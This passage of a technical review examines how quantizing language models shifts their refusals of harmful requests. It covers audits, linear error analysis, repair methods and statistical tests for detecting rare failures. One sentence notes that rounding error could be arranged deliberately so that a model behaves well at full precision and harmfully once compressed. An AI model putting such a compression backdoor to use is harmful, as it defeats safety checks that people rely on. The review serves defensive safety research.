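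A difference in software seems a more likely cause. The AWQ and GPTQ builds ran in the Transformers library while their baselines ran in Ollama, and Banterhearts acknowledges that this may have contributed to the gaps in behaviour. If the two programs formatted prompts differently, for example, or ended replies at different points, both quality and refusals could change even without rounding error. The llama.cpp builds of Llama-3.2-1B ran in Ollama, like their baseline, and none of them gained more than 1.9 points of BERTScore. Running the uncompressed model in Transformers would separate the effects of software and compression.

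Differences in software cannot explain all of the disagreement between audits. The AWQ and GPTQ builds of Qwen2.5-1.5B both ran in Transformers, yet Gemma classified 75.5% of replies from one and 62.3% from the other as refusals, so that gap must come from the compression method. Software also does not always have much effect. When Kaya sent identical tokens to two programs, the uncompressed models behaved about the same in both. Still, the size of Kadadekar's largest losses is uncertain, and software may account for part of the disagreement over Llama-3.2-3B.

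### Measurements inside the builds

Kadadekar also looked for an internal measurement that could identify the dangerous builds, using the six uncompressed models and the eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds. Three of the four candidates were almost no help. Neither the change in a model's uncertainty about the first token nor the change in its general confidence separated the dangerous builds from the rest. The refusal direction also failed to separate them, because its cosine similarity to the original stayed above 0.97 even in builds that had lost most of their refusals.

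The fourth measurement compared quantization error in what Kadadekar calls safety-associated neurons, the 5% in each layer whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts, with the error in other neurons. The error was 1.39 times as large in the safety-associated neurons, a difference far too consistent to be chance. This is some evidence that error is larger in the parts of a model that respond to harmful requests, which is the worry behind premise 2. But neurons that respond very differently to two sets of prompts may be more active in general, which would give them larger errors anyway.

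The ratio was about the same in dangerous builds as in the others, so it could not be used to distinguish them. With only eleven compressed builds, these comparisons could easily have missed a moderate relationship, but they make it unlikely that one simple internal measurement would have been enough to identify the dangerous builds.

### Collapse at different precisions

Auditors who use the same method on different models can reach opposite conclusions. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* tested attention-cache quantization on five models and found that refusals began to collapse at 6 bits in Qwen-2.5-7B, 4 bits in Mistral-7B, 3 bits in DeepSeek-7B, and 2 bits in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. At 3 bits, DeepSeek lost 51.6% of its refusals, while Gemma was almost unaffected.

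Perplexity gave a clear warning in some models but not in others. At 6 bits, Qwen's perplexity was 1,803 times its original value, and its score on an instruction-following test fell from 69.5% to 16.8%. Almost any check would catch a failure like that, and many of its replies may have been too garbled to count as real compliance. Mistral's perplexity hardly moved as its refusals fell. Llama's perplexity would have given a false alarm at 3 bits, where it had climbed to 31.0 although the model still kept nearly all its refusals.

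The models also differ in which layers matter. Rounding only the first layer's cache to 3 bits flipped 68.8% of Qwen's refusals. In Yi-1.5-9B, no single layer flipped more than 23.5%, but 33 of its 48 layers each flipped more than 10%. Keeping the first two layers at 16 bits reduced Qwen's loss with a 4-bit cache from 90.3% to 1.9%, but reduced Gemma's loss with a 2-bit cache only from 92.0% to 79.2%.

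Larger models kept more of their refusals at moderate precision. Mistral-Small, with 24 billion weights, kept its refusals at 4 bits, where Mistral-7B began to lose them. Size did not help under the heaviest compression. Qwen-2.5-72B lost 98.4% of its refusals at 2 bits. The largest model in Kadadekar's audit has 7.6 billion weights, so the audit may overstate the damage 4-bit compression does to larger models.

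The number format can change how many refusals a model loses, even at the same bit width. With an 8-bit cache, Qwen-2.5-7B lost 0.2% of its refusals when the stored values were evenly spaced, 7.1% with one floating-point format, and 30.3% with another that keeps fewer significant digits.

The choice of prompts can reverse an audit's conclusion. With a 2-bit cache, Yi-1.5-9B refused 85.2% of harmless prompts, up from 2.0%, but complied with 54.9% of the harmful prompts it had previously refused. It had largely lost the ability to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. An auditor who tested only harmless prompts would conclude that the model was far too cautious, while one who tested only harmful prompts would conclude that it was dangerously compliant.

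### Two models that shifted in opposite directions

Kaya compressed three chat models with 3 or 4 billion weights to 4 bits by simple rounding, and compared each build with its original on the same prompts. One test used 562 harmful requests, each followed by the start of a compliant reply. The 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content in 24.2% of cases, up from 18.0% for the original. In the other test, the models received the 400 jailbreak prompts mentioned earlier and wrote the whole reply themselves. The 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of these prompts, down from 45.0% for the original. Neither the third model, Qwen3-4B, nor Kaya's main 8-bit builds changed significantly in either test.

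Llama's apparent improvement in safety came with more refusals of harmless requests. Refusals rose from 9.5% to 15.2% when harmless requests imitated the style of a jailbreak, but hardly changed when they were plainly worded. The build apparently became more sensitive to the style rather than better at recognizing harm. This exploratory comparison is suggestive at best, because it rests on 22 changed replies, 17 toward refusal and 5 away from it. Qwen3-4B moved the other way, with refusals of harmless requests in a jailbreak style falling from 21.0% to 12.4%.

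Each shift appeared in only one of the two tests. Someone who used only the jailbreak prompts would have found that 4-bit rounding had no effect on Qwen2.5-3B and made Llama refuse more often. Someone who used only the other test would have found that rounding harmed Qwen2.5-3B and had no effect on Llama.

The estimates also depended on who judged the replies. Kaya labelled 400 pairs of replies from the first test by hand, without knowing which build wrote each reply. For Qwen2.5-3B, these labels put the increase in harmful replies at 19.4 points, with a wide confidence interval of 6.0 to 33.4, compared with 6.2 points from the model judge. Most replies reached the 128-token limit. When a reply was cut off just as it began to help, the model judge tended to pass it, whereas Kaya counted it as harmful. Both sets of labels showed a shift towards compliance in Qwen2.5-3B but not in the other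 two models.

### Errors of equal size with different effects

Kaya's comparison of formats does not support the simple explanation that compression makes a model generally worse and refusal declines along with everything else. In the table, the weight error is the typical size of the error in a weight matrix relative to the matrix. The last two columns give the change, in percentage points, in harmful continuations for Qwen2.5-3B and in compliance with jailbreak prompts for Llama-3.2-3B.

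| Build | Bits per weight | Weight error | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rounding | 4.50 | 9% | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | 12% | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | – | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | 11% | – | −5.2 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | – | −1.2 | +2.5 |

(Kaya excluded the GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-3B because it was defective.)

MXFP4 had larger weight errors than simple rounding and predicted ordinary text less well, yet it did not shift Qwen2.5-3B at all. Bits per weight don't explain the results either. A finer version of simple rounding uses 5.00 bits per weight, the same as Q4_K_M, but it shifted Qwen2.5-3B by 4.1 points, while Q4_K_M caused no significant shift.

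Kaya then separated the effect of the error's size from that of its pattern. The 4-bit build has weights W + E, where W is the original weights and E is the error from simple rounding. Kaya added altered versions of E to uncompressed copies of each model. Three copies contained the same errors in shuffled order, and three others contained random noise of the same size. In further copies, Kaya reversed, halved or doubled E. The table gives the shifts in percentage points, measured as before.

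| Weights | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| W − E (reversed) | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| W + ½E | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| W + E (the 4-bit build) | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| W + 2E | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Shuffled or random, average of six | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Shuffled or random, range | −2.5 to +2.7 | −7.3 to +6.5 |

The shuffled and random errors were the same size as the real error but on average had almost no effect on Llama's tendency to refuse, so size alone does not explain the shift towards refusal. Reversing the real error also reversed the estimated shift. Neither result for the reversed error is clearly different from zero by itself, but both differ clearly from the results for the real error.

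The averages hide some large individual effects. One shuffled copy of Llama complied 7.3 points less often than the original, and one noisy copy complied 6.5 points more often. The six shifts have a standard deviation of about 5 points, partly because only 400 prompts were tested. The real shift of −10.3 is less than two standard deviations from their mean, so it would not be extraordinary for a random error. (For Qwen2.5-3B, the real shift is nearly three standard deviations away.) Real rounding may therefore have no special tendency to change refusals, and may be one of many possible errors that each have their own effect.

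### Why the size of an error does not fix its effect

A linear approximation fits most of this pattern. Let g be the gradient of a refusal margin, which lists how fast the margin grows as each weight increases. If the weight error E is small, then

change in margin ≈ g · E

For an error of size ‖E‖, this change can be anything from −‖g‖ × ‖E‖ to ‖g‖ × ‖E‖. Suppose there are only two weights and g = (3, −1). The four errors below all have the same length.

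| Error | Change in margin |
|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | +0.2 |
| (−0.1, −0.1) | −0.2 |
| (0.1, −0.1) | +0.4 |
| (−0.1, 0.1) | −0.4 |

Reversing an error reverses its effect, and the four effects average to zero, much as in Kaya's experiment. A bound on layer output error also restricts only how far the output moves, not which way. The refusal rate shifts only if the changes also point the same way on many prompts, which can happen because all prompts pass through the same altered weights. Each build has its own error E, so audits of different builds of the same model can disagree.

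By the same reasoning, someone can arrange rounding error deliberately, so that a model behaves well at full precision and badly once compressed.

The approximation also explains why a likelihood check can miss a shift in refusals. Kaya measured how well each build predicted the original model's own replies to harmless prompts. The shift in refusals grows roughly in proportion to the error, but the loss on Kaya's measure, like KL divergence, grows roughly with the square of the error. Halving the error in Llama reduced the shift from 10.3 points to 5.8, but it cut the likelihood loss by about seven-eighths, from 0.038 to 0.005 nats per token. A loss of 0.005 nats per token raises perplexity by 0.5%, which few people would notice.

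A smaller error bound still helps. If the linear pattern holds, halving the error will typically halve the shift in refusals. But perplexity will improve faster than refusals do, so a compressed model can look nearly perfect on ordinary text while its refusals remain somewhat shifted.

### What carries over to codebooks

None of these audits covers weights quantized with a learned codebook. But the linear approximation applies to any small weight error, so product quantization could also shift refusals in either direction. There is little reason to expect the shift to go the same way as in a scalar build. Kaya compared the weight errors of different methods with those of simple rounding and found a median cosine similarity of about 0.3 for GPTQ and 0.1 for MXFP4. Errors from k-means depend on the codebooks and on how the method groups the weights, so they are probably no more similar to rounding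 errors than these are.

Refusal rates might even shift in different directions in two product-quantized builds with identical settings. K-means often starts from random centroids, so separate runs can produce different errors of almost the same size. Comparing refusals across several such runs would show how much of the shift depends on chance.

It is more plausible that the same inputs will be vulnerable. Chang and colleagues found that different scalar methods mostly damage the same documents, and traced this to activations in the original model. The original model also determines which refusals have narrow margins. Prompts that flip in a scalar build are therefore worth testing in a codebook build, although they may not flip there, or may flip in the opposite direction.

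Kadadekar's contrast between formats is harder to apply to product quantization. AWQ and GPTQ use calibration text, as AQLM and QuIP# do, but plain product quantization does not. If calibration caused the lost refusals, plain product quantization would avoid that problem. But the formats Kadadekar compared also differed in software, and in Kaya's tests the largest shifts came from formats that use no calibration text. Rotating values before rounding, a step related to the one in QuIP#, does not guarantee that refusals are preserved either. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* reports that rotating the cache made the loss of refusals worse in one of eight settings.

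The linear approximation should also become inaccurate at very low precision, where the errors are no longer small. All four of the 2-bit AQLM and QuIP# builds in the previous section gave fewer safe replies than their originals. If each build were equally likely to shift either way, this would happen one time in 16. Four builds of two models are not much evidence, but they suggest that heavy compression weakens refusals somewhat, whatever the pattern of the error.

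## Quantizing with refusal in the objective

Calibrated methods minimize error on ordinary text because researchers choose to calibrate on it, though the mathematics doesn't require it. Someone quantizing a model can give harmful prompts more weight or add a term to the objective that directly favours refusal. Most experiments so far use scalar rounding, so much of what follows about codebooks is inference.

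### Giving harmful prompts more weight

Let S_text be the average of xxᵀ over ordinary text, and S_harm the average over harmful prompts followed by the original model's refusals. A weighted objective replaces S in the trace identity with

S_q = (1 − q) × S_text + q × S_harm

GPTQ, GPTVQ and QuIP# already take such a matrix as input, so they would need no other change. The weight q replaces p in the e/p bound. Raising q from 0.1% to 10% lowers the limit on the mean squared error for harmful prompts from 1,000 times the overall mean to 10 times. The limit on the typical error, the square root of the mean squared error, falls from about 32 times to about 3 times. Ordinary text loses little protection, since its limit rises only from 1.001 to 1.11 times the mean.

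The overall mean also changes because the method now makes different choices. In the earlier example of a row with two weights, candidate A has a weighted error of 1 + 3q and candidate B has one of 100q. When q is 0.1%, the method chooses B, whose error is 0.1 against 1.003 for A. When q is 10%, it chooses A, whose error is 1.3 against 10 for B. Choosing A instead of B reduces the squared error on the rare input from 100 to 4 and raises the error on the common input from 0 to 1. The choice changes when q is about 1%, so even a modest weight on the rare input can be enough to change it.

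The existing harmful prompts can count for more, so the sample doesn't need additional ones. If they make up 0.1% of it, counting each one 111 times raises their weight to 10%. With only a handful of harmful prompts, though, the method would fit their peculiarities.

The weight also has to fall on the tokens that decide whether the model refuses. If a 200-token refusal has three such tokens, they make up only 0.15% of the average even when harmful exchanges make up 10%, so their average error can be up to 667 times the overall mean. Counting only the end of the prompt and the first few tokens of the reply would put more of the weight on them.

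So far this is arithmetic. The nearest experiment, by Chhabra and Khalili, supports the idea, but it used pruning.

### The contrastive alignment loss

Wee and colleagues use no harmful prompts at all. Their method estimates what safety training changed by comparing the chat model with its base model, on ordinary text:

1. At each position, compute the next-token probabilities of the base model, the chat model and the compressed model.
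2. Pick the 500 tokens that the chat model considers most likely, and the 500 on which the chat and base models differ most. Rescale the probabilities within each set so that they add up to one.
3. Compute the loss, with α = 0.75:

   loss = KL(chat ‖ compressed) on the first set − α × KL(base ‖ compressed) on the second

4. Adjust a set of rotations and scaling factors to lower the loss, then round the weights with GPTQ.

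The first term pulls the compressed model towards the chat model, and the second pushes it away from the base model. Without rounding, the rotations and scaling factors cancel out and leave the output unchanged, so the loss can act only through the rounding error, by favouring errors that push in a safer direction. This fits Kaya's finding that errors of equal size can move refusals in opposite directions.

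The table compares four objectives for Llama-3.1-8B, with both weights and activations at 4 bits. The original model scored 62.6% on SafetyBench and had a perplexity of 7.23.

| Objective | Output error | Perplexity | SafetyBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared output error | 0.437 | 8.37 | 57.2 |
| KL, all tokens | 0.449 | 8.28 | 58.0 |
| KL, likeliest tokens only | 0.457 | 8.29 | 57.5 |
| Contrastive loss | 0.456 | 8.41 | 60.1 |

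The build with the smallest output error had the lowest safety score, although the first three scores are close together. The 2.6-point gain over the third row is probably overstated, because Wee and colleagues chose α after comparing values on SafetyBench itself. The other values they tried gave between 58.1% and 59.0%. The gains were smaller on other models: 0.8 points for Llama-2-7B and 0.3 for Qwen2-7B. The method takes only about 26 minutes on one data-centre GPU for Llama-2-7B, compared with 22 minutes for the method it builds on, but it requires the base model, which some developers don't release.

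SafetyBench is also a poor measure of refusal. A test of Qwen2-7B on the harmful requests in AdvBench provides better evidence, and the contrastive build had the lowest rate of successful attacks there. Those requests are nothing like the Wikipedia text in the objective, so the improvement carried over to new material. Wee and colleagues did not test whether the build also refused more harmless requests.

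The loss has no minimum, although the paper argues that, with α = 1 and no token selection, it is lowest when the compressed model exactly matches the chat model. Suppose the only tokens are "I" and "Here", and the chat model gives "Here" a probability of 5% while the base model gives it 60%. With α = 0.75, a compressed model that matches the chat model has a loss of −0.86, but one that gives "Here" only 1% has a loss of −1.53. The loss keeps falling as that probability approaches zero, so it favours a model that departs further from the base model than the chat model does. In practice, the limited freedom of the rotations and scaling factors restricts how far the compressed model can depart, and choosing tokens by difference also helps. Without that selection, setting α to 1 raised the perplexity to 69,031.

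### Repairing a finished build

Q-resafe, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, starts from a build that already exists and trains it to prefer the original model's replies:

1. Give each prompt to both the original model and the build. Label the original's reply as preferred and the build's reply as rejected.
2. Score every weight by |weight × gradient|, where the gradient is that of the loss on a reply, averaged over a set of prompts. Mark the highest-scoring 60% as safety-critical, and repeat the scoring from time to time.
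3. Train a correction to the marked weights, leaving the others alone.
4. Round the correction to the build's low-bit format and add it to the weights.

The training uses direct preference optimization, a standard way to learn from pairs of replies. For each pair, the loss is

log( 1 + e^(−βd) ), where d = log( P(preferred) / P₀(preferred) ) − log( P(rejected) / P₀(rejected) )

P is the probability that the corrected build gives a reply, P₀ is the same probability before correction, and β sets how strongly the loss reacts. The loss starts at 0.69 and falls as the build moves probability from its own earlier replies to the original model's. No one has to label replies as safe or harmful, but if the build gave a safer reply than the original, the training would still count it as worse.

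Before compression, Llama-2-7B-Chat failed on 0.3% of harmful requests. The repaired builds failed on 1.6% at 8 bits, 1.8% at 4 bits, 5.9% at 3 bits and 12.4% at 2 bits, while unrepaired AQLM builds failed on 17% to 40%. Both sets of builds used the same system prompt, which told the model to "always execute users' instructions", so failures may be less common under ordinary settings.

The 4-bit repair took 1.2 GPU-hours, compared with 2.1 when Chen and colleagues corrected every weight. Correcting only the top 20% took half an hour but left a failure rate of 13.9%. Correcting only selected weights saves time, but it doesn't seem to protect general quality, which is its other purpose. The conversation score was 7.1 with 60% of the weights corrected and 7.3 with all of them. Both scores are higher than the original model's 6.65, so the training evidently did more than restore the original.

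For these results, the objective contained only harmless conversations, which were very different from the AdvBench prompts used in the test. In other runs, the examples and test prompts both came from AdvBench, which makes the test much weaker. Even then, with ten harmful examples, the repaired 4-bit Llama build failed on 13.5% of requests, compared with 77.4% for AQLM. Chen and colleagues measured general quality but not refusals of harmless requests.

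Surprisingly, harmless conversations were enough to restore refusals. The most likely reason is that training on the original model's replies undid the damage caused by tuning during compression. Plain product quantization involves no such tuning, so the same repair might be less effective for it.

Chen and colleagues list AQLM among the possible starting points, but whenever they name the model they repaired, it was quantized with a scalar method. Codebooks make the repair harder because adding a correction to a centroid usually doesn't produce another centroid. The method would have to store the correction separately or reassign the indices.

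### Learning the quantization parameters

Tan and colleagues address a different kind of damage. Fine-tuning a chat model on new data often weakens its refusals, especially if some of the data is harmful. Their method, Q-realign, uses the compression step to restore the refusals.

1. Take the chat model as it was before fine-tuning and record each layer's activations on 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, averaged over tokens. Fit a linear classifier u·h + b that separates the two groups. In every layer of three models, its accuracy exceeded 90%.
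2. Compress the fine-tuned model with adjustable quantization parameters. Some of them rescale channels, and others set the range beyond which the method clips large weights.
3. Choose the parameters of each layer to minimize the sum of two terms:

   harmless prompts: ‖Wh − Ŵĥ‖²

   harmful prompts: λ × log( 1 + exp( −(u·ĥ + b) ) )

Here h and ĥ are the layer's activations before and after quantization, and λ weights the second term. That term is 0.69 when an activation lies on the classifier's boundary and 0.05 when it lies 3 units inside the harmful side. Minimizing it therefore moves the activations of harmful prompts to where the original chat model would have recognized them as harmful.

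This objective deliberately moves the activations on harmful prompts, without limiting the output error there, because the fine-tuned model's outputs on those prompts need to change. Refusals can therefore improve as that error grows.

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on general instructions, 10% of them harmful. The fine-tuned model gave harmful replies to 44.2% of the test requests. The 8-bit Q-realign version gave harmful replies to 8.7%, and its general-knowledge score fell only from 48.3% to 47.8%. Q-realign also lowered the harmful reply rate from 67.1% to 4.0% for Gemma2-9B and from 60.4% to 5.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. It took about 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card for the 7-billion-weight model.

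The method worked less well at lower precision. With 4-bit weights, the harmful rate was 13.6% and the general-knowledge score was 45.4%. Quantizing activations to 4 bits as well lowered the harmful rate to 2.9%, but only because the model became incoherent, scoring 28.4% on general knowledge. Calibrating only on harmful prompts had the same effect, because there were no harmless prompts to preserve the model's other behavior. The default mix is 150 harmful prompts and 50 harmless ones.

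The harmful calibration prompts came from BeaverTails and the test requests from AdvBench, so the method was tested on new prompts. Both sets, however, consist largely of plain requests for harm. Tan and colleagues report no test of harmless requests that look alarming, and a general-knowledge exam would not reveal whether the model refuses more of them after compression. They also did not test whether the method preserves refusals in a model whose refusals were all intact before compression.

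### Applying the idea to codebooks

Weighted k-means is the most direct way to make plain product quantization account for refusals. It gives each weight an importance f and minimizes the sum of f × (squared error), so each centroid is the importance-weighted average of the weights assigned to it. If weights of 0.2 and 0.6 share a centroid and are equally important, the centroid is 0.4. If the first is nine times as important, the centroid moves to 0.24, so the first weight's error falls from 0.2 to 0.04 and the second's rises from 0.2 to 0.36.

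In product quantization, all the sub-vectors in a subspace come from the same columns and receive the same inputs. If f depends only on the size of those inputs, it cancels out of the centroid formula and affects only which centroid each sub-vector is assigned to. To affect the centroids too, f must differ between rows, for example by measuring how strongly each weight affects the probability of a refusal.

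One such measure is the squared gradient of the loss on the original model's refusals. It gives more weight to borderline prompts, because the gradient shrinks as the model becomes more certain. Other things being equal, a prompt with a refusal margin of 0 counts about 110 times as much as one with a margin of 3. This may be an advantage, since refusals with narrow margins are the most likely to break. The work on scalar methods did not test this measure in k-means to protect refusals, so its use here is an inference from that work.

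Bit allocation offers another route. RSAVQ, the product quantization method of Xu and colleagues, estimates a sensitivity I for each channel of a layer and treats the total damage as

Σ_c I_c × 2^(−2b_c)

where b_c is the number of bits for channel c. For a fixed total number of bits, the minimum gives one extra bit for every fourfold increase in sensitivity. (The paper makes the bits proportional to log I instead, which is not quite the minimum. With two channels of sensitivity 4 and 64 and six bits to share, the proportional rule gives 1.5 and 4.5 bits and a damage of 0.625. Splitting them into 2 and 4 gives 0.5.)

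Allocation greatly improved general quality. At 2 bits on Llama-2-7B, k-means had a perplexity of 9.20. Steering errors towards less damaging directions lowered it to 7.29, and adding allocation lowered it to 5.81. Xu and colleagues computed sensitivity on general text and measured only perplexity and accuracy. The formula also allows mixing in a sensitivity computed on refusals. If refusals had a weight of 10%, a channel whose sensitivity is 1 on general text and 151 on refusals would have a combined sensitivity of 16 and receive two extra bits. Whether this would preserve any refusals is untested.

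A third option is to keep the weights most critical to safety at higher precision. Chen and colleagues kept these weights at 16 bits and rounded the rest to 4 bits with AWQ, without any training. Under an attack that varies the sampling settings, the original Llama-2 model failed on 25.1% of requests, the ordinary AWQ build on 42.4%, and the protected build on 25.0%.

Al Hakim and colleagues also tested this on AWQ. They score each weight by its squared gradient on 128 AdvBench examples, subtract its squared gradient on general instructions, and add a similar score for fairness. They tested the results on other collections of harmful requests. On one of these, HEx-PHI, Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful replies was 9.7% before quantization, 9.0% after AWQ, and 7.3% after AWQ with protection.

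Both studies protect 60% of the weights in their standard setting. With those weights at 16 bits and the rest at 4 bits, a model averages 11.2 bits per weight, so it is larger than an ordinary 8-bit build. Even with 20% protected, the lowest share that Al Hakim and colleagues tried, the average is 6.4 bits, not counting the storage needed to record which weights are protected.

Scattered high-precision weights also slow a model down. *AlignQuant* (2026) explains that weights are harder to pack and convert when precision changes within the regular blocks that a GPU stores and multiplies. Its method stores all the weights in a block at either 4 or 8 bits. A product-quantized file could hold a short list of exceptions with less overhead. Keeping 1% of the weights in a 4,096-column layer at 16 bits, each with a 12-bit column number, adds about 0.28 bits per weight. No experiment covered here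 shows that keeping so few weights at high precision would protect refusals, in a product-quantized model or any other.

### A new average, and new side effects

Reweighting still limits only the average error over the chosen safety prompts. If one kind of request makes up a share r of those prompts, its share of the whole objective is q × r, and the limit on its error is e/(qr). When q is 10%, a kind that makes up 1% of the safety prompts has a total share of 0.1%, so its limit is 1,000 times the mean, the same as for all harmful prompts before reweighting. The average sets no limit on the error for requests of a kind missing from the sample, such as those in a new disguise or another language. Minimizing the largest error among several groups of prompts would protect small groups better, but someone would still have to think of each group.

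Protecting refusals can also change other behaviour. Al Hakim and colleagues kept 20% of Llama-3.1-8B's weights at 16 bits, selecting them by the Q-resafe score. Compared with ordinary AWQ, harmful replies on one test fell from 6.0% to 3.4%, but two measures of social bias got slightly worse. The increases in bias are too small to prove much, and selecting weights by a combined score for safety and fairness avoided them. But when they used that score to select 20% of the weights, accuracy on SafetyBench fell from 75.9% to 73.8%.

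A larger change appeared in Korean. The original Llama model gave safe replies to 15.2% of harmful Korean requests, the AWQ build to 9.6%, and the build with 60% of its weights protected to 66.1%. If protection only preserved the original's behaviour, the last figure should have been close to 15%, so the method evidently changed that behaviour. The build may have become better at recognizing harm in Korean, or it may refuse more requests in general. The results don't show which, because none of the study's four safety benchmarks measures refusal of harmless requests.

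An objective that rewards refusing harmful requests without protecting answers to similar harmless ones may make the model refuse both. Kaya's 4-bit Llama build shows the risk, since its extra caution extended to harmless requests written in a jailbreak style. The natural remedy is to add such harmless requests to the objective, paired with the original model's helpful answers. They would need their own weight. If they and the harmful prompts each made up 5% of the average, the limit on each group's error would be 20 times the mean.

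## Testing a compressed model for rare failures

An average refusal rate can hide lost refusals in two ways. Some prompts may flip from refusal to compliance while others flip the other way, so the changes cancel in the average. Comparing the compressed model with the original on each prompt reveals these flips with little extra work. The prompts that fail may also be so rare that the sample contains none of them, and finding them takes many more prompts or better-chosen ones.

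### Comparing a build with its original

A paired test runs the same prompts through the original model and its compressed build, then labels each pair of replies. Kaya ran this test on Llama-3.2-3B and its 4-bit build, using the 400 jailbreak prompts discussed earlier.

| | Build complied | Build did not comply |
|---|---|---|
| Original complied | 126 | 54 |
| Original did not comply | 13 | 207 |

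The 54 and the 13 are flips, so 67 prompts (17%) changed label. The shift is (13 − 54)/400, or −10.3 percentage points.

McNemar's test checks whether the flips favour one direction. If compression had no such tendency, each of the 67 flips would be like a coin toss, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 54 to 13 would be

p = 2 × Σ_{k=0}^{13} C(67, k) / 2^67 ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻⁷

The 333 pairs with matching labels don't enter the calculation. If the same two compliance rates came from separate groups of 400 prompts, p would be about 0.003, because differences between the prompts would add noise. The p-value also depends on the total number of flips. If 200 prompts flipped one way and 159 the other, the net change would still be 41, but p would be about 0.035.

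McNemar's test compares the number of changes in each direction, so it does not detect changes that cancel out. In one of the 4-bit tests by Shewale and colleagues, a chat model acting as a judge changed 6.4% of its decisions, but 94 got worse and 96 got better, so p was 0.94. A refusal test should therefore also report how many prompts the original model refused and the compressed model answered, such as the 13 in Kaya's table.

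A high p-value doesn't show that nothing changed, since the test may have been too small to detect a change. Kaya treats a build as equivalent to its original only if the 90% confidence interval for the shift lies within 5 points of zero. If 10% of prompts flip and the flips balance exactly, the interval from 100 prompts extends about 5.2 points each way, which is too wide to establish equivalence even though the measured shift is zero. With 400 prompts, it extends about 2.6 points each way. Narrowing it to 1 point each way would take about 2,700 prompts.

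The final test should also use new prompts. On the first 200 prompts Kaya tried, the 4-bit build of Qwen3-4B complied 10.0 points more often than the original. On 400 new prompts, the difference was 3.8 points and no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests.

### A baseline for flips

Some flips mean only that a prompt was close to the boundary. Two of the original models gave exactly the same replies when Kaya reran them with greedy decoding. But in the test that supplied a compliant opening, the 8-bit builds matched only 7% to 35% of the originals' replies word for word, although they predicted ordinary text almost as well as the originals. These 8-bit builds flipped 3% to 10% of labels, and the 4-bit builds flipped about twice as many.

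An 8-bit build provides a baseline for how many labels change under a very small disturbance, and repeated sampling from the original model provides another. Labels differed on 18.9% of prompts between two sampled runs of the original Llama model, and on 19.4% between a sampled run of the original and one of the 4-bit build. Under sampling, the 4-bit build's label changes were barely distinguishable from ordinary randomness.

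*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* measures several baselines on the same 2,400 questions. Blagojevich and Sunderland restarted the server with identical settings, ran the 16-bit models in a different program, changed how many requests the program processed together, and swapped the low-level code for one type of layer. The table gives the number of changed decisions. vLLM and llama.cpp are programs for running models.

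| Change | 9-billion-weight model | 27-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Restart in llama.cpp, 16-bit | 0 | 0 |
| Restart in vLLM, 16-bit | 0 | 4 |
| Restart in vLLM, FP8 | 5 | 0 |
| Restart in vLLM, NVFP4 | 20 | 22 |
| Different program, 16-bit | 6 to 8 | 13 to 16 |
| Batch of 8 instead of 1 | 8 | 15 |
| Different low-level code | 10 | 14 |
| Compression to Q8_0 (8-bit) | 21 | 25 |
| Compression to FP8 (8-bit) | 51 | 39 |
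| Compression to Q4_K_M (4-bit) | 139 | 84 |
| Compression to NVFP4 (4-bit) | 139 | 136 |

FP8 changed more decisions than a restart, and 8-bit compression changed more than switching programs, both contrary to what Blagojevich and Sunderland had predicted. An 8-bit build is still a useful baseline for a 4-bit one, but some of its changed decisions come from compression rather than noise.

One restart can also understate the noise. Three runs of the larger model's NVFP4 build differed from one another by 4, 22 and 22 decisions. Chat replies are probably noisier, since one changed token can alter everything after it. The study also cites work in which changing only the program moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points. The original and the build should therefore run in the same program. Kadadekar compared most AWQ and GPTQ builds with an original run in a different program.

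### Totals that hide changes

Comparing accuracy alone would miss most of the changes that compression made to the larger model's answers. On the full set of 31,275 questions, the Q4_K_M build got only six fewer right than the original, but its answers differed on 1,000 questions: 436 went from right to wrong, 430 from wrong to right, and 134 from one wrong answer to another.

Hua and colleagues found the same pattern in social bias, using about 85,000 questions from 13 datasets. The 21% flip rate mentioned earlier came from a set of multi-turn conversations, while two multiple-choice sets had rates of 13% to 14%. The multiple-choice figures are more reliable, because the conversations were labelled by a safety classifier that had poor precision on two of the other open-ended sets. Compression to 4 bits caused four to six times as many changes as compression to 8 bits, which suggests that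 most of the 4-bit flips were not background noise.

The changes also varied by social group. Bias got worse by up to 18.6% for some groups and improved by up to 14.1% for others, and the two could cancel in the total. A refusal test that reports only an overall rate could miss a loss confined to one language or one type of request. However, when results are broken down by group, some groups will appear to change by chance. In this study, 17.8% of the comparisons were significant before correction for the number of tests, and 11.4% were significant after it.

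### How many prompts a clean result needs

Suppose that a build fails on a share p of some population of prompts. The probability of seeing no failures in n independent draws is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05 = 2.996. *Sample Size for Pilot Studies and Precision Driven Experiments* (2017) derives this "rule of three" and describes zero-failure tests as standard for checking laboratory animals for disease.

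| Failure rate to exclude | Prompts needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

A clean result on 100 prompts is therefore compatible with a failure rate of nearly 3%.

A small test may also be unable to distinguish a dangerous failure rate from an acceptable one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, that finds no failures. That result is about 14 times as likely if the failure rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it barely helps distinguish those two rates.

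The 3/n bound assumes that the prompts are independent. A tester learns much less from 30,000 rewordings of the same 300 requests than from 30,000 different requests. The bound also assumes that the judge catches every failure. For Qwen2.5-3B, Kaya's model judge labeled 21.1% of replies that continued a compliant opening as harmful, while human labelers put the figure at 38.3%. If a judge catches only 55% of failures and finds none in n prompts, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 5.4/n instead of 3/n.

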